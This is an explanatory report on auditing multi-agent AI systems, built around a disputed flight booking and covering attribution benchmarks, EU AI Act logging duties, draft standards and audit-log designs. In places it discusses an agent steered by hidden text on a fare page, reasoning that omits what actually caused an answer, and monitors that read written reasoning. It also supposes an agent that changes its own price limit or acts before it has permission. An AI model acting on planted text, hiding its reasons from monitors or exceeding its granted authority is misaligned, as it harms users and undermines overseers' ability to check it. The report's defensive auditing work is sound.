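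Nian and colleagues exclude deliberate removal or forgery of the signal, so their work doesn't cover the booking dispute, where anyone who holds agent-42's key, including the registry, could generate text that appears to come from agent-42. An operator also needs control over how its model picks tokens, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The messages that matter may also be too short to carry a watermark. "Economy is full" has only a few tokens, and an order whose fare class must be either "economy" or "business" leaves almost no room for one.

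The method also recovers only the order of the agents' passages, not who sent messages to whom. It is probably most useful for long reports by cooperating agents.

### Which agent made the mistake?

An auditor who knows who said what still has to work out where the booking went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

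In the original tests, the method that was best at naming the agent got it right 53.5% of the time but identified the exact step only 14.2% of the time. The tests used models from early 2025 or before. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are now mainly a historical baseline and should not be applied to newer models.

Nian and colleagues ran three of the benchmark's procedures again in 2026, but with Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show what the best current models can do. They do show that the procedure matters:

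| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Read one step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the mistake | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Reading the whole log was the best procedure for identifying the agent but the worst for finding the step. An auditor using a model for this should probably try more than one procedure and read the log herself if their results differ.

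The researchers then removed the agents' names from the logs. Because every agent now had the same name, accuracy at naming the agent fell to between 0% and 4%. With implicit execution tracing, it recovered to between 21% and 25%. Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time in a run with four agents, so Nian and colleagues are generous in describing the traced result as usable attribution.

More recent methods use experiments to look for the cause. According to Wang and colleagues, AgenTracer replays runs with changes and inserts faults, while Aegis creates pairs of good and bad runs with known errors. Because researchers insert the mistakes themselves, they have a reliable answer to compare with. But an inserted mistake may be easier to find than one that agents make naturally.

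The booking shows a problem that better models wouldn't remove. Agent-42 might have bought an economy seat if the airline's agent had told the truth, but it would also have avoided the expensive ticket by respecting the price limit. Who&When's definition would select the airline's false report because it came first. A court might still hold the agency responsible because it ignored a clear limit. Wang and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for provenance graphs in general, since annotators can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. A high score on such a benchmark would therefore mean agreement with its annotators, which is useful but doesn't establish who is liable.

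### Does the written reasoning show the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor will naturally look there first. One of the PROV-AGENT queries, for example, retrieves the model's response to find the reasoning behind a decision.

But written reasoning is self-reported, like the stated reasons in a framework log. Wang and colleagues point out that it can mention a document that had no effect or omit one that did. They don't test this, but others have.

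*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones could be quite different. But the experiment shows that a fluent and relevant explanation can leave out the actual cause.

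Other work suggests that written reasoning is a more reliable record when the task is difficult. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when models needed to reason in writing to carry out a harmful task, they struggled to hide the task from a monitor that read the reasoning. Models can easily follow a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down, but they would find it harder to follow a plan with many steps that way.

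Choosing between two fares is closer to the multiple-choice question, so hidden text could lead agent-42 to pick business class without its reasoning mentioning that text. If the agent had instead searched for a forgotten password, logged in to another system and changed the price limit there, its reasoning would be more likely to reveal the plan. An auditor can therefore treat a suspicious passage as a strong lead, but shouldn't conclude from innocent-looking reasoning that nothing improper influenced the choice.

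She may not have the full reasoning either. Some model providers have a second model summarize it and return only the summary, so that is what the agency's log would contain.

### Running the decision again

A better test is to repeat the decision with one input removed. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun isn't enough. The auditor can run the saved prompt a hundred times with the hidden text and a hundred times without it, then compare how often the model picks business class.

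She should also test combinations. Suppose she gets these invented results:

| In the prompt | Business class chosen, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hidden text and false seat report | 92 |
| False seat report only | 90 |
| Hidden text only | 88 |
| Neither | 4 |

If she had removed only the hidden text, the number would have fallen from 92 to 90, and she might have concluded that the fare page played no part. If she had removed only the seat report, she might have concluded the same about the airline. The last row shows that the number fell sharply only when both were removed, because either one alone was enough to keep it high. With ten suspicious inputs there would be 1,024 combinations, so she would have to choose which ones to test.

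These numbers measure what the model tends to do, but they can't prove what happened inside it at 10:41 on the day of the booking. They are still much better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because another expert can repeat the test and, if the prompt is genuine, the agency can't influence the result.

To make this possible, the agency has to keep the complete prompt, including its instructions and any notes from memory, along with the model's exact version and settings. The same model also has to be available, since the hidden text that misled it might not affect a newer one. Providers regularly retire old versions, so an expert who examines the dispute two years later may have a complete record of the decision but be unable to rerun it.

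## Who may keep and read the records, and what does the law require?

To rerun agent-42's choice of fare, an expert needs the complete prompt, which may contain the user's name, her date of birth and notes about her earlier trips. The user wants the agency to keep that prompt until she has her refund, and probably to delete it afterwards. The agency may prefer to delete it immediately. Europe's main law on AI logs doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't apply to travel bookings.

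### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, so they don't cover most AI. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two high-risk groups. Annex I covers safety components of already regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and law enforcement.

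An agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act only if it does one of the listed jobs, although Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) tells developers that theirs is "probably high-risk". Booking a flight isn't a listed job, but assessing a person's credit is. If the user wants to pay in instalments and the agency's agent asks a lender's agent to assess her credit, the lender's system is high-risk. The agency's agent probably isn't, because it only passes on her income.

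The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring agent on a rented model is both. People who use AI for private purposes don't count as deployers, so they have no logging duties.

| Article | Who | Duty |
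|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the logs to help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or undergoes a substantial modification. The logs must also help the provider monitor the system after its release and help deployers monitor its operation.

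*Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override that minimum. Lenders and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

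### What the law leaves open

The Act prescribes no log format. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

The four articles also don't mention tamper-evidence. Help Net Security's contributor argues that logs have "zero" value as evidence if the operator can silently alter them and can't show that it didn't. This is too strong, because courts routinely accept ordinary business records, and an auditor can compare them with the counterparty's records. The contributor is also developing a product that signs agents' actions with a key the agents don't hold.

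The biggest gap for interactions between agents is that each duty concerns a single system. The lender's log might show that the agency's agent reported an income of 20,000 euros. If the user had told the agency 40,000, the error happened before the lender's log began. No article requires the agency to keep the user's message, or the two companies to use a shared identifier. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, versions of the training data, and an ID for the run that produced the model, which are useful records but also cover only one system.

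*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, finds a similar gap when people work with AI. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls can't meet Article 12 in high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Whether Article 12 requires more than these logs is open to interpretation, and no finished European standard settles it yet. But the gap the paper describes is real, and it is probably wider when work passes between two companies.

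The Act also gives the customer no right to read the logs. Under Article 21, an authority can request them from a provider if it gives reasons. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation, but not to the records behind it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps the customer more because it covers ordinary bookings too. She can ask each company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which should include her request for a cheap flight if the agency still has it. She can't demand the agency's commercial rules.

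### Two standards in preparation

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The Commission will review each finished standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law.

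Two of the drafts are about logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how AI systems in general should log events, and prEN 18229-1 applies it to the AI Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment (the enquiry stage). *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that ISO has published the international version or is about to. The European version is still a final draft.

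CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives a publication date of May 2027. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the usual final vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If that happens here, any requested rules on exchanges between companies will not appear in the first edition.

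The draft defines traceability as the ability to use a system's logs to reconstruct how it was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it worked as intended. The definition doesn't include customers or counterparties among those who can check. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so an overpriced ticket wouldn't count, but a discriminatory refusal of credit might.

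Two other parts of the draft would help an auditor. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a log could record that the airline never acknowledged an order.

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to covering interactions between agents. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft from November 2025, allows but doesn't require a system's logs to include data from "interacting AI systems", for example when one hands over a decision to another. Checks that nobody has tampered with the data are also optional. Organisations must identify their own needs for protecting the integrity of logs, but they have to make related events traceable only if this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. Two companies could therefore both follow these clauses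 and still produce logs that an auditor can't connect.

### Erasing a record from a log that can't forget

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if a law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Otherwise it has to erase the data, but transparency logs are designed to stop anyone from removing records.

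The usual solution is to store only a hash of each message in the log and keep the message itself in an ordinary database. If the agency deletes the message, the log's proofs still work because they depend only on the hash.

This doesn't protect a short or predictable message. Suppose the agency has deleted the message "Traveller born 14 March 1988, limit 250 euros", but its hash is still in a public log. The agency's software writes all such messages in the same form, so an outsider only has to guess the date and the limit. With about 36,500 birth dates in a century and 1,000 possible limits in whole euros up to 1,000, there are 36.5 million possible messages. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in under four seconds, and the one with the matching hash is the deleted message.

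The agency can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, before hashing:

```
c = H( salt || message )
```

Only *c* goes into the log, while the salt stays in the database with the message. With a 128-bit salt, the outsider would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for every possible message, which no computer can do. An auditor who receives the message and the salt can check them against *c* with a single calculation. To erase the record, the agency deletes the message and the salt.

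The agency needs to store the salts separately from the hashes, because anyone who had both could test guesses about what the records contain. This differs from website passwords, whose salts are often stored next to the hashes. Each record also needs its own salt. If the agency used one salt for everything, an auditor who was shown it in one dispute could test guesses about every other customer.

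After a record is erased, the auditor can tell where it was in the log but not what it contained. A dishonest agency could therefore delete the customer's price limit and cite her privacy as the reason. To make this harder, the agency could log each deletion as a new event, with the reason and the person who authorised it. If the logged reason is "customer's request" and she never made one, she has a strong argument against the agency.

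Erasing data at one company also leaves copies at the others. The GDPR generally requires the company to tell recipients about the erasure, but the airline may have its own grounds for keeping the order.

### What an identifier reveals

Even a log without message text can reveal a lot. If the agency sends the airline nine requests with the same trace ID, the airline knows that one task led to all nine, and when the agency sent them. A customer who checks the same flight nine times in a day might pay more for it. The nested "act" claims in a token can reveal which assistant she uses. Two-sided logs also reveal business information, because the agency attaches a sequence number to each message. If the number is 5,210 on Monday and 9,730 at the same time on Tuesday, the airline knows that the agency made 4,520 log entries in a day.

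If the agency asks two airlines for offers under one trace ID, the airlines could compare logs and discover that they are bidding for the same customer.

The agency can avoid this with pairwise identifiers, which are different for each counterparty. For each booking it picks a random key *k* and computes:

```
ID for airline X = HMAC( k, "airline X" )
ID for airline Y = HMAC( k, "airline Y" )
```

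Without *k*, the airlines can't tell that the two IDs belong together. In a dispute, the agency gives *k* to the auditor, who recomputes both IDs without learning anything about other bookings. Some login services already give each website a different identifier for the same person.

The drawback is that only the agency, which may be the party at fault, can connect the records. The agency could reduce this problem by giving *k* to the user's operator when it starts work. The operator could then compute the airline's ID, but it would also learn more about whom the agency deals with.

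Another remedy is to encrypt the shared trace ID with the public key of an auditor all the companies have agreed on in advance. The airline stores the encrypted ID with its order but can't read it. The encryption must include fresh randomness each time. Otherwise the same trace ID would always produce the same encrypted text, which the two airlines could compare.

| Method | What the airlines learn | Who can connect the records |
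|---|---|---|
| One shared trace ID | Which requests belong together, also across companies if they compare logs | Anyone with two of the logs |
| Pairwise identifiers | Only which of their own requests belong together | The agency, and anyone it gives *k* to |
| Trace ID encrypted to an auditor | Nothing from the encrypted ID alone | The auditor |

Encrypting to an auditor works only if the auditor is chosen before the dispute and keeps her key safe for years. Someone who stole the key could read the identifiers in every log that uses it, and if the auditor lost it, nobody could read them. Splitting the key so that any three of five organisations must cooperate to use it reduces both risks, but makes each investigation slower. The airline also can't check what it is storing, so a dishonest agency could send random bytes and nobody would notice until the auditor tried to decrypt them.

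### Messages that gateways can't read

A gateway where an encrypted connection ends can read and log the messages it passes on. With end-to-end encryption, only the two agents have the keys, so a gateway between them can log the sender, recipient, time and size of each message, but not its contents.

Encrypting messages so that the gateway cannot read them protects customers if an intruder breaks into the gateway or its owner tries to read their conversations. It also removes what may be the only readable copy of the conversation outside the two companies in dispute. Each company can still log its own copy before encrypting or after decrypting, but no one can check those logs against an independent gateway's copy.

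Some encrypted messaging systems deliberately make authorship deniable by authenticating messages with a shared secret instead of a signature. This helps whistleblowers, but it makes it harder to prove who placed an order in a refund dispute, so agents should sign orders before encrypting them.

A gateway can also act as a witness without reading the messages. Facebook introduced a technique called message franking in 2016, so that people could report abuse in encrypted chats. Adapted to the flight booking, it would work like this:

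1. The agency's agent computes a salted hash of its order. It encrypts the order and the salt for the airline, and sends the hash alongside in readable form.
2. The gateway signs the hash together with the sender, the recipient and the time.
3. The airline decrypts the order, recomputes the hash, and rejects the order if the two hashes differ.
4. In a dispute, the airline shows the auditor the order, the salt and the gateway's signature.

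The auditor then knows that this exact order passed through the gateway at that time, although the gateway never read its contents. If both companies have deleted the order, the signature proves only that the agency sent something.

### A complaint on day 45

Suppose the user booked on 15 September 2026 and complains 45 days later, on 30 October. The agency keeps its logs for 30 days, and the airline keeps its logs for six months.

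Logs are commonly kept for 30 days. Google Cloud's logging service keeps most logs for that long by default, but it keeps certain audit logs, such as those of administrators' changes, for 400 days. The event history in AWS CloudTrail covers 90 days unless the customer sets up longer storage. According to its API documentation, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, and some customers can get approval to have their content left out of them.

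If the agency uses AWS and rents a model on OpenAI's default terms, this is what remains:

| Record | Kept until | What it shows on 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's log of the user's request, the prompt and the agent's stated reason | 15 October | Nothing |
| Model provider's copy of the prompt and answer | 15 October at the latest | Nothing |
| CloudTrail's event history | 14 December | The agent fetched the password for the airline's system |
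| Airline's log of the seat report, the order and the sale | 15 March 2027 | The agency ordered business class after hearing that economy was full |
| User's operator's log of her request and the agency's replies | Depends on the operator | Whether her agent passed on the price limit |

The airline can show that it sold what the agency ordered. It may struggle to show that economy was full, because its seat inventory changes constantly and it may not have kept the figures from 10:41. The agency can claim it never received a price limit, and no one can use its logs to disprove that any longer. If the agency registered a salted hash of the request in a transparency log, the hash is still there, but it is useless without the message and the salt.

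The case therefore depends mostly on the last row. If the user's operator kept the message with the agency's signed receipt for it, the agency's deletion hardly matters. If the operator kept only its own copy of the message, the agency can dispute that it arrived. A company should itself keep any evidence it may need, because its counterparty may have no reason to do so.

Under the GDPR, a user who needs her personal data for a legal claim can ask a company to keep it when the company no longer needs it, but she has to ask before the company deletes it. Courts can also order companies to keep data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

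If the AI Act's high-risk rules applied to this booking, the agency would have to keep its logs until at least March, so a complaint on day 45 would be in time. But six months is still short compared with the several years people have to sue in many European countries. It may also be too short for a traveller who books in September for a trip in May and first notices that her fare is non-refundable when she tries to cancel in April, after the airline has deleted its log. For bookings, companies should probably count the retention period from the date of travel.

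## How well do the tools work when combined?

If all three companies still have their logs when the user complains, somebody has to combine the logs. Her assistant's operator has her message, the agency has a token with a scope, and the airline has a record of the sale, but no common format links these records. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose one in the draft that contains the flight example.

The proposals leave the existing standards mostly unchanged. They mainly add common record formats and an *audit context*, a set of identifiers that accompanies each request so that the records can be joined later. In her request for an IETF session, Kühlewind listed the data model for records as the only entirely new piece, while everything else would adapt or extend an existing standard.

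### Who writes which record?

In this architecture there is no central observer, and each participant records its own behaviour. There are four types of record:

- An *interaction record* contains a prompt, an answer, an approval or a refusal. Conversations between agents belong here too.
- An *action record* contains an operation, such as a ticket sale, at the boundary where it took effect.
- A *delegation record* shows who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
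- An *authorization transition record* shows a change of permission, with the state before and after, the trigger and the party responsible. An auditor who puts these records in order can work out which permissions applied at any moment.

The draft is unclear about who writes action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent and gives outside services a separate "service record", which isn't one of the four record types. Later passages place the action record at the service's boundary. If the record is to be used in a dispute, the airline should write it, as with any boundary record.

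The audit context contains an ID for the whole task, the ID of the preceding event, the acting agent, the party it acts for, the delegation chain and a reference to the current permissions. It could travel inside an access token or in new web headers such as "Audit-Trace-ID". Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest the existing trace headers as a possible basis, but those contain nothing about identity or authority.

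An auditing service then converts the records to the common format, signs them with its own key and registers them in a transparency log. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this service to be independent of the user, the agent and the tool. They also permit two cheaper arrangements, in which either the agent's host program does the recording or each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with. They warn that the second option requires more trust in the operators. It is probably still the most realistic option for small companies, and a copy held by a company with opposing interests protects fairly well against later edits.

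| Part of the trail | Existing standard | Still to be written |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | WIMSE workload credentials | Labels that distinguish AI agents from tools and people |
| Its authority | OAuth, including token exchange and identity chaining | A delegation record that both companies can interpret |
| Links between requests | Web headers, possibly W3C's trace context | The audit headers |
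| The software that made a record | RATS | How a record refers to the hardware evidence |
| Proof that a record existed | SCITT | Which issuers and record types a log should accept |
| Searches by an auditor | None | An optional query interface |

The draft presents the items in the last column as potential work, and the field names in its samples are placeholders.

### The booking trail, step by step

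Suppose all three operators use the architecture, and the audit context gives the booking the identifier t-88. At 10:41:30 the user writes to her assistant, agent-7. The assistant's operator records the message and the permission it created:

```
{ "event_id": "int-1", "type": "interaction",
  "trace_id": "t-88", "parent_id": null, "timestamp": "10:41:30",
  "actor": "user-123",
  "content": "Book me a cheap flight, 250 euros at most" }

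{ "event_id": "auth-1", "type": "authorization_transition",
  "trace_id": "t-88", "parent_id": "int-1", "timestamp": "10:41:31",
  "previous_state": {},
  "new_state": { "scope": "tickets.buy", "max_price": "250 EUR" },
  "trigger": "user_request", "actor": "user-123" }
```

A second later, agent-7 passes the task to agent-42 at the agency:

```
{ "event_id": "del-1", "type": "delegation",
  "trace_id": "t-88", "parent_id": "int-1", "timestamp": "10:41:32",
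  "delegator": "agent-7", "delegatee": "agent-42",
  "scope": "tickets.buy", "constraints": { "max_price": "250 EUR" } }
```

The agency makes two interaction records. In int-2, from 10:41:33, agent-42 receives the request for a cheap flight for up to 250 euros. In int-3, from 10:41:42, the airline's agent answers that economy is full. Agent-42 then orders the ticket, and the agency records what authority it passed on:

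```
{ "event_id": "del-2", "type": "delegation",
  "trace_id": "t-88", "parent_id": "int-2", "timestamp": "10:41:45",
  "delegator": "agent-42", "delegatee": "airline-tickets",
  "scope": "tickets.buy", "constraints": {} }
```

Finally, the airline records the sale, by its own slightly fast clock:

```
{ "event_id": "act-1", "type": "action",
  "trace_id": "t-88", "parent_id": "del-2", "timestamp": "10:42:02",
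  "actor": "agent-42", "on_behalf_of": "user-123",
  "action": { "operation": "issue_ticket", "fare": "business",
              "refundable": false, "price": "1140 EUR" } }
```

The fare, the refund rule and the price are additions to the draft's format. The draft's sample shows that an agent called a calendar's "create_event" operation, but not which event it created. A ticket record that followed this sample would identify the action only as "issue_ticket", so the auditor couldn't tell whether the ticket was for business class or economy.

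She starts at act-1 and follows the parent IDs backwards, checking each record for the price limit:

| Record | Written by | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| act-1, the sale | Airline | None, and the price was 1,140 euros |
| del-2, the order | Agency | None |
| int-2, the request as received | Agency | 250 euros |
| del-1, the request as sent | User's operator | 250 euros |
| int-1 and auth-1, the user's wish | User's operator | 250 euros |

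The limit disappeared inside the agency, between 10:41:33 and 10:41:45. The user's agent passed it to the agency, but the airline never received it. The most convincing record is int-2, because the agency wrote it and it harms the agency's case.

No authorization transition record shows that the limit was raised, so the user probably didn't approve a more expensive fare. But this is weaker evidence, since her operator might have failed to record an approval. If the airline's answer about economy seats was false, that is grounds for a separate complaint.

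The auditor can't get that answer by following the parent IDs. Each sample record has room for only one parent, and del-2 already lists the user's request there, so she has to find int-3 by searching for everything with the identifier t-88. The trail also doesn't show why agent-42 dropped the limit. She needs the complete prompt to find that out.

Permission records can reveal problems that a service's log would miss. In the draft's samples, Agent-42 uses write permission to create a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't extend its permission from reading to writing until 10:02. The mismatch is presumably accidental, but in real records it would mean that the agent acted two minutes before it was allowed to.

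### If one company's records are missing

The agency could hand over nothing, or delete its logs after 30 days. The auditor would then have no int-2, int-3 or del-2.

| Question | Answer without the agency's records |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent-42, if the airline kept the signed order and the credential |
| On whose authority? | Partly known: the user's operator can show the limit it sent, and the airline can show that none arrived |
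| What did the agents say and do? | Partly known: each surviving company has its own side of its conversation with the agency |
| In what order, and through which steps? | Partly known: t-88 still connects the two sets of records, but the steps between them are missing |
| On what information, and why? | Unknown |
| Are the records unaltered and complete? | She can check the surviving records, and can see that at least del-2 is missing because act-1 names it as its parent |

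She can still narrow the fault down to the agency or its connection with the user's agent, and a signed receipt from the agency would rule out the connection.

If the user's operator lost its records instead, an int-2 that contained the limit would still show that the agency was at fault. If int-2 didn't contain the limit, either agent-7 dropped it or the agency falsified int-2, and the auditor couldn't tell which. Under a draft on delegation receipts submitted to the IETF, the user signs the delegation record with her own key, and the record goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. Her limit would then survive the loss of her operator's records, provided the log kept the full delegation record.

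Without the airline's records, the auditor could still get the fare class from the user's ticket and the order from the agency's records. But the auditor would have only the agency's word that the airline's agent said economy was full, unless the airline had signed that answer.

### Four other designs

Sharif (2026) pays more attention to timing in *Agent Audit Trail*, which requires the software to mark each record as written before, during or after the action. If a policy check refuses an action, the software must record the refusal before the action could have run, because a refusal recorded later doesn't show that anything stopped the agent. For systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, the software must write a record before every action that changes something outside the agent.

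If the agency followed this rule, it would have a record of its decision to buy business class that was made before the ticket existed. However, the agency's own software supplies the "before" label, and an independent time stamp is optional. To protect privacy, the format also stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text, so the agency would have to store the original wording, including the word "cheap", somewhere else. Sharif's August draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Act applies in full, although the EU had already postponed the logging duties.

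*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording the conversation itself. A record includes the messages, the tool calls and their results, system events and any reasoning the model outputs, and the whole record can be signed. The format was clearly designed with coding agents in mind, because it has optional fields for which lines of which files an agent wrote. Kühlewind and Birkholz name it as their main candidate for recording dialogue between a user and her agent, but they name no candidate for dialogue between two agents.

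According to slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, the format provides "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove that, because the signer could have signed a record of a conversation that never happened. The draft also relies on attestation and transparency logs, which make such fabrication harder but don't rule it out.

The proposed InterSAGE architecture would sign a hash chain of each agent's actions with the agent's protected key. An agent's signed permissions can only be narrowed as they pass from its developer to the running program. Zou and colleagues compared InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts on a list of features they chose, and concluded that only InterSAGE covers identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability in one architecture. However, they work out only five of its nine security aspects in detail. The other four, including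 the accountability for actions that an auditor needs, are mostly placeholders.

#### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, from Bindschaedler and colleagues, is the only one of these designs with published measurements. It records each event in eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of its software, and the delegation behind it. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers forbid customers to log it.

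The delegation part includes the hash of the requesting agent's record. In the booking, the agency's log would contain the hash of del-1, so if the user's operator later added a price limit to del-1, the record would no longer match the hash. A trace ID doesn't give this protection, because it stays the same when somebody edits the record.

The researchers tested the system mainly on simulated workloads of up to 10,000 events:

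| | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to record an event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Time for the slowest 1% | At least 31 microseconds | At least 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

Compared with the plain log, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model. The paper's summary describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as added, but those are the totals per event. The slowest events are those at which the software prepares a new root for the blockchain, and it could do this in the background.

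To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log at ten positions for each type of attack. These are the numbers of attempts detected:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep a second version of the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

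The hash chain missed only changes to the last record. These results show that the program implements the mathematics correctly, but not that it records everything.

Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, at the fees the researchers assumed. At one event per second, a dishonest operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite a record before the root was published.

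The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant record. This precision helps an investigator with a large log. But the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and text search is a weak baseline.

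In a simulated dispute between two companies, even the plain logs contained enough information to settle the question. The blockchain let a neutral party check the records without trusting either company's server. The only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total and no approvals or delegations. Nobody has yet shown that the system works in a real dispute between two operators.

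#### How the designs compare

| | Audit architecture | Agent Audit Trail | Conversation records | InterSAGE | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Workload credential | Agent's ID and a stated trust level | Details of the agent and its model | Identity card with four signatures | Recorder's and requester's identities |
| On whose authority? | Delegation and permission records | Delegations and policy decisions | Little beyond the conversation | Signed permissions that can only shrink | Approvals and delegated scope |
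| What did they say and do? | Conversations and actions | Actions, with hashes of the content | Conversations and tool calls | Signed actions | Tool calls and effects |
| In what order? | Links across companies | Chain within one session | Links within one session | Signed chain of actions | Chain, with a link to the requester's log |
| On what information, and why? | Prompts, and reasoning if available | Hashes, and optionally the model's name | Prompts, and reasoning if available | Not worked out | Hashes of sources, but no reasoning |
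| Unaltered and complete? | Optional log and attestation | Hash chain, optional signature | Signature, optional log | Signed hash chain | Detects changes but not omissions |
| Evidence that it works | Proposal only | Proposal only | Proposal only | Proposal only | Tests, mostly on simulated data |

The first three are individual Internet-Drafts and the last two are preprints. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July, and the request's public history gives no reason. Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, relayed a reviewer's remark that the proposal overlaps considerably with four existing working groups. He and Kühlewind called it "early work".

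Other drafts overlap with these. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines another signed record of agents' actions, issued by the operator. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three drafts that cite the conversation format. Birkholz co-wrote one of them, and another would put the format inside vCon, an existing IETF format for recorded conversations.

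### Where the records don't join

The assembled booking trail depended on every company copying t-88 and using the same names, but real companies may do neither. Kühlewind and Birkholz haven't settled how their trace ID would relate to the trace ID in ordinary tracing, so one booking could have an A2A context ID, an OpenTelemetry trace ID and an audit trace ID. If the agency forwards only the OpenTelemetry ID, the airline might record the sale under a new audit ID, t-91. The auditor would then again have to match records by details such as the passenger's name.

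Agents' names are also hard to match across companies' records. The sample records leave out the agent's trust domain, and the airline may list agent-42 only as account 7. To match the names, an auditor needs each company's list as it was on the day of the booking, but nobody is required to keep old versions.

#### Two versions of the delegation chain

The delegation chain would appear twice, once in the token's nested "act" claims and once as a simpler list in the audit context. The two could differ if, for example, the token named the user, agent-7 and agent-42 but the list left out agent-7. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose to specify how to reconcile the two versions, but haven't done so.

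According to the paper, the user should be the subject of every token issued for her task. In its sample token, however, the subject is agent-42, there is no "act" claim, and the user (user-123) appears only in the audit list. Software that reads the standard claims would therefore treat agent-42 as acting for itself, while software that reads the audit list would treat it as acting for user-123.

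If the list arrives in an unsigned web header, an auditor should probably trust the token more, because any company along the route could have changed the header. The agency might also hide the list. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that, to protect privacy, a company could replace the chain with a meaningless identifier before a request leaves its network, and keep the key in its own store. Only the agency could then restore the chain for an auditor, as with pairwise identifiers.

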